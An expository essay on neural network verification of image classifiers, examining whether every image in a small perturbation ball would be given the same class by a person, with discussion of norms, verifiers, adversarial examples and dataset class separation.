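# Do people see one class inside a small perturbation ball? The assumption behind neural network verification

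## What a robustness proof for an image classifier says

Neural network verification means trying to prove mathematically how a neural network behaves on a whole set of inputs, including inputs that nobody has tried. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which engineers set by training it on examples. The networks discussed here are image classifiers, which take in a picture and return one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". In most proofs about them, a program shows that the classifier gives the same label to a chosen picture and to every version of it altered by up to a certain amount. Researchers often take such a proof as evidence that the classifier is right about all the altered pictures. That inference assumes that a person would also give all of those pictures the same label as the original (the same-class assumption). Whether the assumption is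 true depends on which pictures the proof covers.

### Images, classes and distances

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. In an ordinary image file, each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide the values by 255 to put them on a scale from 0 to 1.

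The network computes one score per class from these numbers and assigns the image to the class with the highest score. N(x) denotes the class that the network N assigns to the image x. The decision region of a class is the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class. Every possible input falls into some decision region, including the great majority, which look like television static.

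A norm expresses the size of a change as a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length: square every change, add the squares, take the root. The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that changed at all (it is not a norm in the strict sense, since doubling a change does not double the count). They can disagree badly about which of two changes is the larger:

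| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value goes up by 8 steps out of 255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 1,024 pixels |
| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 1.73 | 1 pixel |

The two changes are almost equal in size under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞ the single white pixel is about thirty times as large as the other change, and under ℓ0 it is a thousandth as large. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) lists these norms as the ones used in practice, and notes that a distance between inputs should ideally reflect how similar they look to people.

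Given a norm, the perturbation ball is the set of all inputs x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where x is the image at the centre and ε is the radius. Under ℓ∞ the ball is a box, because each value can move up or down by ε independently. A radius of 8/255 means eight steps on the scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Radii of this order are common. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of CIFAR-10 problems at 2/255 and 8/255 in the yearly contest between verification programs.

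### Local robustness and the programs that prove it

A network is locally robust at x with radius ε if

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, N(x′) = N(x).

Geometrically, the whole ball lies inside one decision region. Le and Cao (2026) use the same formula in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, and it has changed little since the field began.

The equation compares two outputs of the network, so it can hold even when N(x) is wrong. A network that labels every picture "frog" satisfies it at every image and every radius. Researchers therefore also report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a proof exists. Ordinary accuracy doesn't predict that share well. Le and Cao trained ten networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. All ten reached about 99.4% accuracy. At an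 ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, less than two of the 255 steps in pixel brightness, a verifier could prove robustness for an average of 54% of the test images, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across networks.

A verifier takes a network, a specification (the formal statement of what it must prove) and usually a time limit. It may find a proof, which is the certificate, or a counterexample, which is an input in the ball that the network classifies differently from the centre. If it runs out of time or stops before finding either, it remains unknown whether the network meets the specification.

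The leading verifiers compute with ranges of values. Suppose a unit in the first layer subtracts one pixel value from another, and the ball lets the first value vary from 0.5 to 0.6 and the second from 0.1 to 0.2. The unit's output then lies between 0.3 and 0.5 for every image in the ball, so the verifier doesn't have to check the images individually. It computes such ranges layer by layer until it has a lower bound on how far the score of class N(x) exceeds that of each other class. If all these bounds are above zero, the network assigns N(x) to every image in the ball. If some bound is below zero, the network may still be robust, because the ranges are conservative and widen from layer to layer. The verifier then splits the problem into smaller cases and computes bounds for each, a method called branch and bound.

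Proving robustness is slow. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Ladner and colleagues describe classifies 83.5% of test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0% at radius 2/255. The verifier had reached no answer after 1,000 seconds for 6.6% of the images, and for 14.3% with a wider version of the same network.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but a certificate is only as reliable as the program that produced it. The contest's scoring reflects this by awarding 10 points for a right answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one. Even so, Ladner and colleagues list eight of the thirteen competing tools with at least one result that was incorrect or lacked its counterexample (the winning tool had one such result).

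A verifier is sound if everything it declares proven is true. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that verifiers are sound, at best, about an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers. Real computers round, so in single precision 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 instead of 1, and the order of the additions can change the result. Szász and colleagues used such effects to build networks that pass verification but behave incorrectly on particular hardware or software. This is a serious problem for deployment, but it concerns arithmetic and would remain even if the same-class assumption held everywhere.

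### Why trying many images is not enough

Running the network on a few million images drawn from the ball would take much less computation than a proof, but it can miss errors. At radius 8/255, each color value away from the ends of the scale has 17 possible settings, so the ball around a CIFAR-10 image holds up to 17³⁰⁷² different image files, a number with about 3,780 digits. A sample can cover only a negligible fraction of these, so it is likely to find errors only if they are common, and often they are not.

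The evidence goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They expected a good classifier to be stable under small changes, since a small perturbation "cannot change the object category of an image". To look for failures, they used an optimisation procedure that took an image and a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would make the network return that label. It worked for every sample on every network they studied. They could make AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of quite different photographs "ostrich", with changes that were hard to see even when the original and altered images were side by side. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Many of them also misled other networks trained on different images.

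Szegedy and colleagues described these images as lying in "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. In their digit experiments, crafted changes with an average size of 0.058 (root mean square per pixel, on the 0 to 1 scale) made one small network misclassify every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, though it was nearly twice as large.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a weighted sum to explain why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. Suppose a score multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight of typical size m and adds up the results. If every value moves by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, all the terms increase and the score rises by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, that is about 96m. If the directions are random instead, most of the changes cancel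 and the typical shift is nearer 1.7m. So a tiny change at each pixel can move the score a long way if the directions match the signs of the weights, but random noise almost never matches them closely. Real networks are not plain sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same method to work. Their fast gradient sign method moves each pixel value by ε in the direction that the gradient indicates will increase the network's error. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a step the size of the smallest bit in an eight-bit image was enough to change a network's answer.

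Directed search of this kind, usually called an attack, is a far better test than random sampling, but it is not a proof. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) concede in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that one can never be certain a given attack has found the worst image in the ball. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 proposed defences that later, better attacks showed to be weaker than first reported. The 2026 contest included problems with planted counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding, to check whether verifiers would wrongly declare such cases safe.

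The usual remedy, adversarial training, also uses attacks. A program searches the ball around each training image for a change that raises the network's error, then adjusts the network so that the altered image gets the original's label. Mądry and colleagues formulated this as minimising the worst-case error over the ball. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a digit classifier's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

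### The person in the background

Nobody looks at the altered images during adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that, instead of a human labeller, the method uses "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". To ask whether a copied label is right, researchers compare it with the oracle, an idealised function that gives the label a person would have given.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define the oracle as a function 𝒪 that takes any input and returns its true class, or the symbol ⊥ if it has none. For example, 𝒪 returns "3" for a clear handwritten 3 and ⊥ for a patch of static. They describe the aim of robust classification as a network that agrees with 𝒪 wherever 𝒪 returns a class, including on strange inputs that would never appear in a test set. The choice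 of oracle depends on the task, and for a tumour scan, Huang and colleagues take it to be a medical expert. No one can compute 𝒪, so experiments have to approximate it by asking several people. Tramèr and colleagues counted an image as having changed class only when more than 70% of their labellers agreed on a new label.

"A small change" can mean three different things, which writing on adversarial examples often fails to distinguish. The oracle makes them easier to tell apart.

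A "small" perturbation can mean one that a person cannot see. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the word this way, for cases where the original and altered images look identical to the human eye. This standard is imprecise because, as Gilmer and colleagues note, whether people spot a difference depends on how much time they have and whether they have any reason to look for one.

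A person can notice a change to an image and still assign it the same class. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers notice the cropping but do not mind, because it is still clearly the same match.

A "small" change can also mean one with a small norm, which can be calculated without a viewer. Mądry and colleagues used the ℓ∞ ball to capture "perceptual similarity", but called more comprehensive notions of similarity an important direction for later research. The norm matches perceptual similarity only loosely. Hardly anyone will notice if a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, yet for most images this change is large in any of the usual norms. Gilmer and colleagues, who are critical of norm balls, accept that people cannot detect a change whose norm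 is small enough. The largest ε for which this holds depends on human vision.

The robustness formula that a verifier checks contains only an image, a radius, a norm for measuring distance and the network N. It does not include the oracle 𝒪 or anything else that refers to people.

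## How safety verification relies on human judgement

One of the early papers on verifying image classifiers did put a person into its definitions. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, start from the problem that image classification has no formal specification in the usual sense. An engineer who verifies a sorting program can write down what "sorted" means. Nobody can write down what makes a picture a picture of a truck, so the standard of correctness has to be what people see. (Huang is also the first author of the 2018 survey that lists the norms in use.)

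### Safety relative to a human observer

Huang and colleagues assume a function f that takes any image and returns the class a person would assign to it. Engineers train the network, f̂, to approximate f from a finite number of labelled examples. So f has the same role as the oracle 𝒪, except that it returns a class for every image, even one that shows nothing recognisable.

The user chooses a region η around the image x, which in the simplest case is a perturbation ball. Assumption 1 of the paper is that a human observer believes each point in η is so close to x that it should have the same class. Under Definition 1, "General Safety", the network is safe for x and η if it gives every point in η the class it gives x.

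Only Assumption 1 refers to the human observer, so a verifier can check Definition 1 without knowing anything about f. The user becomes responsible for Assumption 1 by choosing η.

Huang and colleagues word this premise in several ways, some much stronger than others. In one passage they assume that a human cannot distinguish the points in the region, and infer that the points have the same true class. Elsewhere they want the region to cover visible changes such as scratches, bad weather, different lighting and a new camera angle, provided a person would still assign the same class. In another passage the user specifies the region, either by giving a small diameter or by including all points whose salient features are of the same type.

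Indistinguishability is the safer requirement because it guarantees that the inputs share a class, but it allows only small regions. The argument for correctness needs only that the inputs share a class, and the experiments rely on this weaker requirement, since the authors report that their changes to CIFAR-10 images were "human-recognisable". The user chooses the region, so the premise that everything in it shares a class depends on a choice the user can get wrong. *Meet MASKS* (Hoseinpour Dehkordi, Alizadeh and Movaghar, 2020) restates the definition with a distance ε and a set of permitted manipulations, leaves out the human observer, and remarks that choosing the distance and the manipulations "is not trivial".

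The first experiment in the 2016 paper shows how easily a region can be too large. The network had to tell points above a curve from points below it, so the true class of every point was known. Huang and colleagues took the point (3.59, 1.11) and a square reaching 1.0 from it in each direction, and their tool found that the network's classification changed inside the square. But the network was more than 99% accurate, so its boundary probably follows the curve closely. If so, the curve crosses the square, and the network is correct to put many of the points there in the other class. The square illustrated the search method, but it probably violates Assumption 1.

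### Applying the assumption inside the network

Assumption 1 covers every layer of the network as well as the image. Each layer outputs a list of numbers called activations. Huang and colleagues' tool, DLV, can start its search in a hidden layer (one between the input and the output), because researchers think that deeper layers represent an image in terms more relevant to its class. In their digit network, the first hidden layer has 21,632 activations. DLV selected up to 150 of them, those furthest from the layer's average, and let each rise or fall by up to 1. Taken literally, Assumption 1 then requires a human observer to believe that two lists of 21,632 numbers are close enough to share a class, but people judge images and have no beliefs about such lists.

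Before a person can judge a list of activations, it has to be translated into an image. DLV does this by working backwards through the layers. Some lists correspond to no image, and DLV discards them. Others correspond to several images, which the network must put in the same class because it computes its answer from the activations. A person might put them in different classes.

The procedure also doesn't have a person check the images that a hidden region represents. For one photograph of a street sign, DLV reported the network safe when 20,000 of the 3.2 million activations in the second layer could vary. Nobody knows whether a driver would read the same sign in all the corresponding images. Current definitions, such as the one Le and Cao use, avoid this problem by placing the ball around the image itself, so a person could in principle inspect any image in it.

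### From a certificate to a correct answer

With the oracle 𝒪 in place of f, the argument that a certified network is right has three premises:

- Correct centre: N(x) = 𝒪(x).
- Local robustness: N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ in the ball.
- Same-class assumption: 𝒪(x′) = 𝒪(x) for every x′ in the ball.

It follows that for every x′ in the ball

N(x′) = N(x) = 𝒪(x) = 𝒪(x′),

so the network is right about x′. The label in the test set settles whether the centre is correct, and the verifier proves local robustness. Neither of them bears on the same-class assumption. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, point to the same gap. They show that looking for changes in a classifier's answer amounts to looking for its mistakes only under two conditions, which they call "initial correctness" and "truth proximity". Truth proximity is the same-class assumption.

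Without the same-class assumption, the chain of equations stops at 𝒪(x), the class a person gave the centre. The network then gives every image in the ball that class, and it is wrong about any image a person would class differently. So when the network classifies the centre correctly and a certificate exists, the network is right throughout the ball exactly when the same-class assumption holds there.

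Counterexamples depend on the assumption less than certificates do. A counterexample x′ is a mistake if 𝒪(x′) = 𝒪(x), which a person can check by looking at x′. Huang and colleagues suggest showing counterexamples to human testers. A certificate needs the equation to hold for every image in the ball, which is too many for people to check.

A certificate is useful even without the same-class assumption, because it guarantees that noise smaller than ε will not change the network's answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, used verification in a way that does not depend on how people would classify neighbouring images. For each input, they computed a radius at which a verifier could prove robustness, and rejected the input if the radius was small. On one digit-recognition network, a threshold of 0.01 rejected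 75% of the ordinary images that the network misclassified and only 3% of those it classified correctly.

For some tasks, 𝒪(x) is the right answer even when 𝒪(x′) differs. If dirt on a cheque makes a handwritten 3 look like an 8, the bank wants the 3. Diochnos and colleagues call x′ a "corrupted instance" in such cases, because the goal is to recover the label of the original. This goal can't always be met when an altered image lies within ε of two originals with different labels, because a classifier can't return both labels for the same image.

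### A one-pixel example

A one-pixel image is a simple way to show the geometry. Its brightness runs from 0 to 1, and people call it "dark" below 0.50 and "light" from 0.50 up. The image at the centre of the ball has brightness 0.40. Network A switches from "dark" to "light" at 0.47 and network B at 0.60, so both classify this image correctly.

At ε = 0.05 the ball runs from 0.35 to 0.45. Both networks and people classify everything in it as dark, so both certificates lead to the right conclusion. Network A's boundary is 0.03 lower than the human boundary, and B's is 0.10 higher. The same-class assumption allows this mismatch because it only requires the human boundary to lie outside the ball. The certificate proves that the network's boundary lies outside it too.

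At ε = 0.08, the ball runs from 0.32 to 0.48. The verifier now finds counterexamples for A between 0.47 and 0.48. These are real errors because people still see those images as dark. B is certified and classifies every image in the ball correctly.

At ε = 0.12 the ball runs from 0.28 to 0.52 and contains the human boundary. A's counterexamples now run from 0.47 to 0.52. Those below 0.50 are errors, but from 0.50 upwards A correctly answers "light". B classifies the whole ball as dark, so B gets a certificate even though it is wrong from 0.50 to 0.52. A network with its boundary at exactly 0.50 would never make a mistake, but it would not get a certificate for this ball.

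Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that makes people assign an image x to a different class. Here ε* is 0.10, and the same-class assumption holds at every radius below that. On real images the assumption can fail at smaller radii, because ε* doesn't account for changes that leave an image with no recognisable class.

The table sorts the images in the ball at ε = 0.12 by what the network does and what people see.

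| | People see the class of the centre | People see another class |
|---|---|---|
| **Network keeps its class** | Correct answer (A and B at 0.45) | Invariance error (B at 0.51) |
| **Network changes its class** | Sensitivity error (A at 0.48) | Correct answer that the verifier reports as a counterexample (A at 0.51) |

A sensitivity error occurs when the network's class changes inside the ball but the human class does not, and an invariance error is the reverse. With more than two classes, the bottom right cell can also contain mistakes, because the network's new class may differ from the new human class. If the same-class assumption holds, the right-hand column is empty, every counterexample is a sensitivity error and a certificate rules out all errors in the ball. How often counterexamples on real benchmarks belong in the bottom right cell and how easily an attacker can produce invariance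 errors are empirical questions.

One network can make both sensitivity errors and invariance errors. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows this on an artificial task for which the true classes are known. The classifier has to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. It measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, and still gets nearly every test point right. An attacker can cause a sensitivity error by moving a point around the outer sphere until so much of its length lies in the ignored coordinates that the classifier assigns it to the inner sphere. The attacker can also cause an invariance error by pushing a point from the inner sphere to the outer one along the ignored coordinates, which changes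 its true class but not the classifier's answer. Checking only for changes in the classifier's answer would miss these invariance errors.

### Definitions with and without the oracle

Diochnos and colleagues list three definitions of robustness, which differ in what they compare N(x′) with. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) discusses the two that involve true classes, under different names.

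| N(x′) should equal | Names | Human classes needed | Does a perfect network always pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(x) | Prediction change | None | No |
| 𝒪(x) | Corrupted instance; constant in the ball | That of the centre | No |
| 𝒪(x′) | Error region; exact in the ball | Those of all images in the ball | Yes |

The choice can matter a great deal. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that answer "yes" only if every switch on a list is on. Suppose the true rule lists 10 switches, and a program has learned a rule that lists those 10 and 90 others. In a random setting, about half of the 100 switches are off, so it takes about 50 flips to change the learned rule's answer to "yes". The learned rule is therefore very robust when judged by prediction change. But on average, about 5 of the 10 switches in the true rule are off. Turning those on makes "yes" the right answer while the learned rule still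 gives "no", so about 5 flips are enough for an invariance error.

Both groups prefer the exact definition, which compares N(x′) with 𝒪(x′), mainly because a perfect classifier then has no errors. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of parity, where the class depends on whether a certain set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit in the set changes the true class, so under the constant-in-the-ball definition a perfect classifier fails at every input. The drawback of the exact definition is that someone must supply the true class of inputs outside the training set. Even if someone does, Gourdeau and colleagues say, it is unclear how to compute the error when inputs are real numbers, because a ball then contains infinitely many inputs. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the exact definition as much less studied than the constant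 one.

The 2018 survey by Huang and colleagues uses a "human decision oracle" in some of its definitions. An "erroneous behaviour" is an input on which the network and the oracle disagree. An adversarial example is an input close to x that the oracle assigns to the same class as x but the network does not. The survey's definition of local robustness omits the oracle. In an example about traffic lights, the survey instead approximates the oracle by treating any two inputs within a very small norm distance as the same, which is the same-class assumption.

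The same five researchers also removed the oracle from their definition between a 2019 paper and a 2020 paper. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues defined a "perturbation-based" adversarial example as one that keeps the oracle's class, among other conditions. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues defined the corresponding "sensitivity" adversarial example only by the network's answers and the distance, and stated separately that this assumes an unchanged oracle class. They explain that a definition that relies on the oracle has proven difficult to work with. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) uses the oracle, but not the network, to divide the ball into an "Oracle-Invariant" set, where the human class is the same as at the centre, and an "Oracle-Sensitive" set, where it differs. The same-class assumption is that the Oracle-Sensitive set is empty.

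Liu and colleagues use the oracle to define global robustness over all possible inputs. Wherever the network agrees with the oracle, it must be robust to some minimum radius δ. They conclude that this can hardly be verified, because the input space is huge and no oracle is available. Researchers therefore turn to local robustness on a fixed set of inputs, such as the training images, which already have labels. The one-pixel example shows another problem with the global definition. A perfect network classifies 0.49 correctly but is not robust there at a radius of 0.02, so it fails for any δ of that size or more. It could pass only if there were a wide band between the classes that people would not assign to either.

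Other verification papers leave human judgement out of the formal property, and some don't mention it at all. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) says that changes should be imperceptible, so that people are more likely to see the same class, but the property to be proved concerns only the network. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) explains that the ℓ∞ norm is used instead of human similarity because "similar" is very hard to define formally, and it is unclear, for instance, whether a picture and a crop of it should count. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), research concentrates on local robustness because it remains well defined for images, while specifying what the network should compute is often impractical or impossible. The choice of centres is also informal, since *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that nobody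 has formally characterised which balls are "relevant", so researchers usually take those around the images in a test set.

General specification formats allow for human judgement but do not require it. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack in terms of a set of allowed inputs, a limit on distance and a condition on the network's behaviour. A user could restrict the allowed inputs to realistic changes, such as different brightness. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), a specification pairs a condition Φ on the inputs with a condition Ψ on the network's outputs. For local robustness, Ψ requires a constant label, so human judgement about the images can enter only through Φ. When Φ is a ball around a given image, the user chooses only the norm and the radius.

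## The case that small balls contain only one human class

Whoever runs a verifier chooses the radius ε, and can make it so small that nobody could tell any image in the ball from the one at the centre. People who cannot tell two images apart have no basis for giving them different classes, so every image in such a ball has the same human class as the centre. This argument does not require a theory of how people recognise objects. It works for the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, but not for ℓ0, where the smallest possible change can turn a black pixel white.

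Huang and colleagues relied on this argument. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier given a version that doesn't depend on eyesight. They considered it irrational for a classifier to respond to a difference smaller than one step, because an ordinary image file discards it. If the radius is below half a step, about 0.002, rounding pixel values to the nearest step turns every image in the ball back into the original. The ball therefore contains only one image file, which can't have two human classes.

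At a radius of one full step, the ball around a CIFAR-10 image contains up to 3³⁰⁷² distinct images. A certificate for that ball is useful because networks make sensitivity errors even at radii where the same-class assumption is hard to doubt. A change of one step was enough to fool the ImageNet classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked.

Some changes are easy to see but plainly irrelevant to an image's class. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that each pixel of an MNIST digit means roughly "ink" or "no ink". If every value moves by at most 0.25, ink stays at least 0.75 and blank paper at most 0.25, and they report that people read such images without difficulty. Their images were altered to fool a network, however, and other researchers have since altered digits at a radius of 0.3 so that people read a different number.

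The argument from invisibility fails at the boundary between classes. In the one-pixel example, people call a brightness of 0.499 dark and 0.501 light, but nobody could see the difference. Any rule that divides a continuous range into two classes produces such pairs. Goodfellow and colleagues made their claim only for problems with "well-separated classes", so the argument depends on how close real images come to a boundary between the classes people see.

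### How far apart real classes lie

Nobody can directly measure how far an image is from the boundary where people start to see a different class, but the distance between images with different labels is easy to compute. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched four datasets for the nearest differently labeled training image to each training image. The smallest such distance in a dataset is its class separation. Two of the datasets are SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with nine classes.

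| Dataset | Typical radius (ℓ∞) | Class separation (ℓ∞) | Separation divided by radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

In every row the separation is more than twice the radius, so balls around differently labelled training images never overlap. Test images were also far from training images of other classes, with minimum distances ranging from 0.110 on SVHN to 0.812 on MNIST.

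Yang and colleagues had to remove a few images to get these figures. From SVHN they dropped three of 73,257 training examples: two copies of one photograph, labelled 1 and 5, and a digit that clearly had the wrong label. In Restricted ImageNet, three photographs appeared twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog, and two other examples were very noisy. These look more like clerical errors than evidence that the classes meet. *OCCAM* (2024) reports similar results for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Among 40,000 of the Tiny ImageNet training images, only four were duplicates with conflicting labels.

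The margin is sometimes smaller. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, measured a separation of only 0.067 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Half of that is 0.033, barely more than 8/255 (about 0.031).

### Why separated classes allow a robust classifier

Yang and colleagues call a data distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Their Theorem 4.2 states that such a distribution has a classifier that is right about every input and gives the same answer throughout the ball of radius r around it. The proof constructs one:

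1. Let dist(x, Xᵢ) be the distance from x to the nearest member of class i. Give class i the score fᵢ(x) = dist(x, Xᵢ)/r, and choose the class with the lowest score.
2. Suppose x belongs to class y. Then f_y(x) = 0. Every other class j is at least 2r away, so fⱼ(x) ≥ 2.
3. Move x to a point x′ at most r away. By the triangle inequality, the distance to each class changes by at most r, so each score changes by at most 1.
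4. Therefore f_y(x′) ≤ 1 ≤ fⱼ(x′), and no other class has a lower score than y.

The radius must be strictly less than r, because two classes can tie if x′ lies exactly r from both. With the CIFAR-10 separation, r is 0.106. A change of 0.031 then moves each score by at most 0.29, so the right class scores at most 0.29 and every other class scores at least 1.71.

Separation is necessary as well as sufficient. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that if a classifier is locally robust at radius ε at two inputs and gives them different classes, the inputs must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise the point halfway between them would lie in both balls and need both classes.

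Yang and colleagues concluded that a network does not have to lose accuracy to become robust, contrary to what some researchers had argued. To show that ordinary networks could in principle be both accurate and robust, they trained some with access to the test images. The CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 99.99% under attack at radius 0.031, whereas the best network trained without the test images reached about 52%.

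The theorem guarantees that some classifier gives every point in a ball the label of the ball's centre, and separation ensures that these labels never conflict. The proof doesn't address whether people would agree with those labels.

### Choosing a radius by class separation

Some researchers use class separation to decide how large a ball to test. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, set the radius to half the separation. For CIFAR-10 that is 0.1059, or 27/255, more than three times the usual 8/255. They add random noise of up to this size to the test images and compute

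(accuracy with noise − accuracy without noise) / accuracy without noise.

They interpret any loss of accuracy as avoidable because balls of this size around differently labelled images do not overlap, so some classifier could in theory handle all the noise without losing accuracy. They also state that the radius is unrelated to which changes people can perceive.

The radius may suit a test with random noise, but it is too large for a certificate, which covers every image in the ball. The CIFAR-10 class separation means that two images with different labels are only 54/255 apart. Averaging them value by value gives an image at most 27/255 from each. People cannot assign that image to both classes, so if both labels are correct, the same-class assumption fails at 27/255 for at least one of the two originals. Half the class separation is therefore an upper limit on the radius at which the assumption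 can hold for the whole dataset. The measurement provides no lower limit because it includes none of the images in between.

A single radius for the whole dataset also depends on the closest pair of points with different labels. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) gives an example with four points, two on the left that are 0.2 apart and two on the right that are 1.1 apart. The pair on the left limits a uniform radius to 0.1, although the points on the right could have balls of radius 0.55. The paper proposes giving each example a radius of cρ, where ρ is its distance to the nearest example with a different label. If c is at most 1/2, balls overlap only when their labels match. In one of the paper's constructions, a fixed radius slightly above the suitable value makes the most robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs.

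*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) adjusts the radius for each image during training. The average radius settled at around 11/255, compared with a default of 8/255. Some images ended with radii well above the default and others below it. This fits the idea that some images lie much closer than others to the network's class boundary, which may differ from the boundary people see.

### What the distances leave out

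Yang and colleagues ran a further test that weakens the second argument more than they acknowledge. They assigned the labels at random and measured the separation again. It fell from 0.212 to 0.125 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.737 to 0.231 on MNIST. They emphasise the fall, which suggests that the closest images usually belong to the same class. But both random-label figures are still more than twice the typical radius. By the theorem's construction, a classifier could fit the randomly labelled training images perfectly and be robust around all of them at that radius.

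So datasets can be well separated even when the labels mean nothing to people. The average distance to the nearest image with a different label also hardly depended on the labels. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.476 with random labels and 0.479 with the real ones. Photographs are sparse under ℓ∞, where a large difference in one colour value is enough to put two images far apart.

Park and colleagues tested how well ℓ∞ distance tracks class by giving each test image the label of its nearest training image. On CIFAR-10, the label was wrong about 82% of the time, compared with 90% for random guessing. (Their table labels these figures as accuracy, but the text treats them as error rates, which is the only plausible reading.) They argue that separation between classes is not enough and that images of one class must also lie close together. The classifier in Yang and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem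 only because it measures distances to the complete classes, including images that nobody has collected.

Yang and colleagues accept that some dogs may look like cats, but say that such pictures mostly do not occur in standard datasets. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, disagree. They argue that a camera loses information, so some pictures have no certain label, such as a photograph that looks like a cat but could be a dog seen from behind. They cite a study in which people relabelled CIFAR-10 images and disagreed about the labels of more than a third of them. This shows that the classes are less tidy than the dataset's labels suggest, but not that a third of the images are near a human boundary, since a few people can disagree with a clear majority.

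No classifier can be reliably right about an image whose class is uncertain, or about the whole ball around a clear image if that ball contains an uncertain one. Zhang and Sun used this reasoning to estimate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49% at radius 2/255. The figure depends on a statistical estimate of how each class is distributed across 3,072 dimensions, which is very hard to get right from 50,000 training images. One network in the 2026 verification contest comes within two percentage points of this limit, and could exceed it if enough of the undecided images were verified, so the limit may well be too low.

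Zhang and Sun also estimated how often a certificate covers images of another class. They sampled neighbours of each test image and checked whether the network classified them correctly too, instead of assuming that they shared the test image's label. With this check, the share of images that passed fell from 60.12% to 54.26% on CIFAR-10, and from 73.78% to 41.66% on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) at the much larger radius of 0.1. If these estimates are roughly right, the same-class assumption fails for a minority of certified images even at a radius of 2/255. But the neighbours' classes apparently came from the same statistical model, and no person looked at the neighbours.

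### Why no radius works for every image

The same-class assumption cannot hold at one radius ε for all possible images, no matter how well separated a dataset is. If it did, any two images within ε of each other would have the same human class. A photograph of a cat can fade into one of a truck in equal steps no larger than ε. Each image would then have the same class as the one before it, so people would have to put the cat and the truck in the same class, and they do not. With pixel values between 0 and 1, no two images are more than 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so the fade takes at most 32 steps at ε = 8/255.

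The proof works for any ε above zero, so some images lie arbitrarily close to a human boundary. It still works if the images in the middle of the fade have no recognisable class, because the last recognisable cat is then within ε of an image that people would not call a cat. The proof only requires the space of images to be connected, so that one can get from the cat to the truck without jumping a gap. Image files have gaps between pixel values, but each gap is only one step of 1/255, so a radius that works for every file has to be smaller than 1/255.

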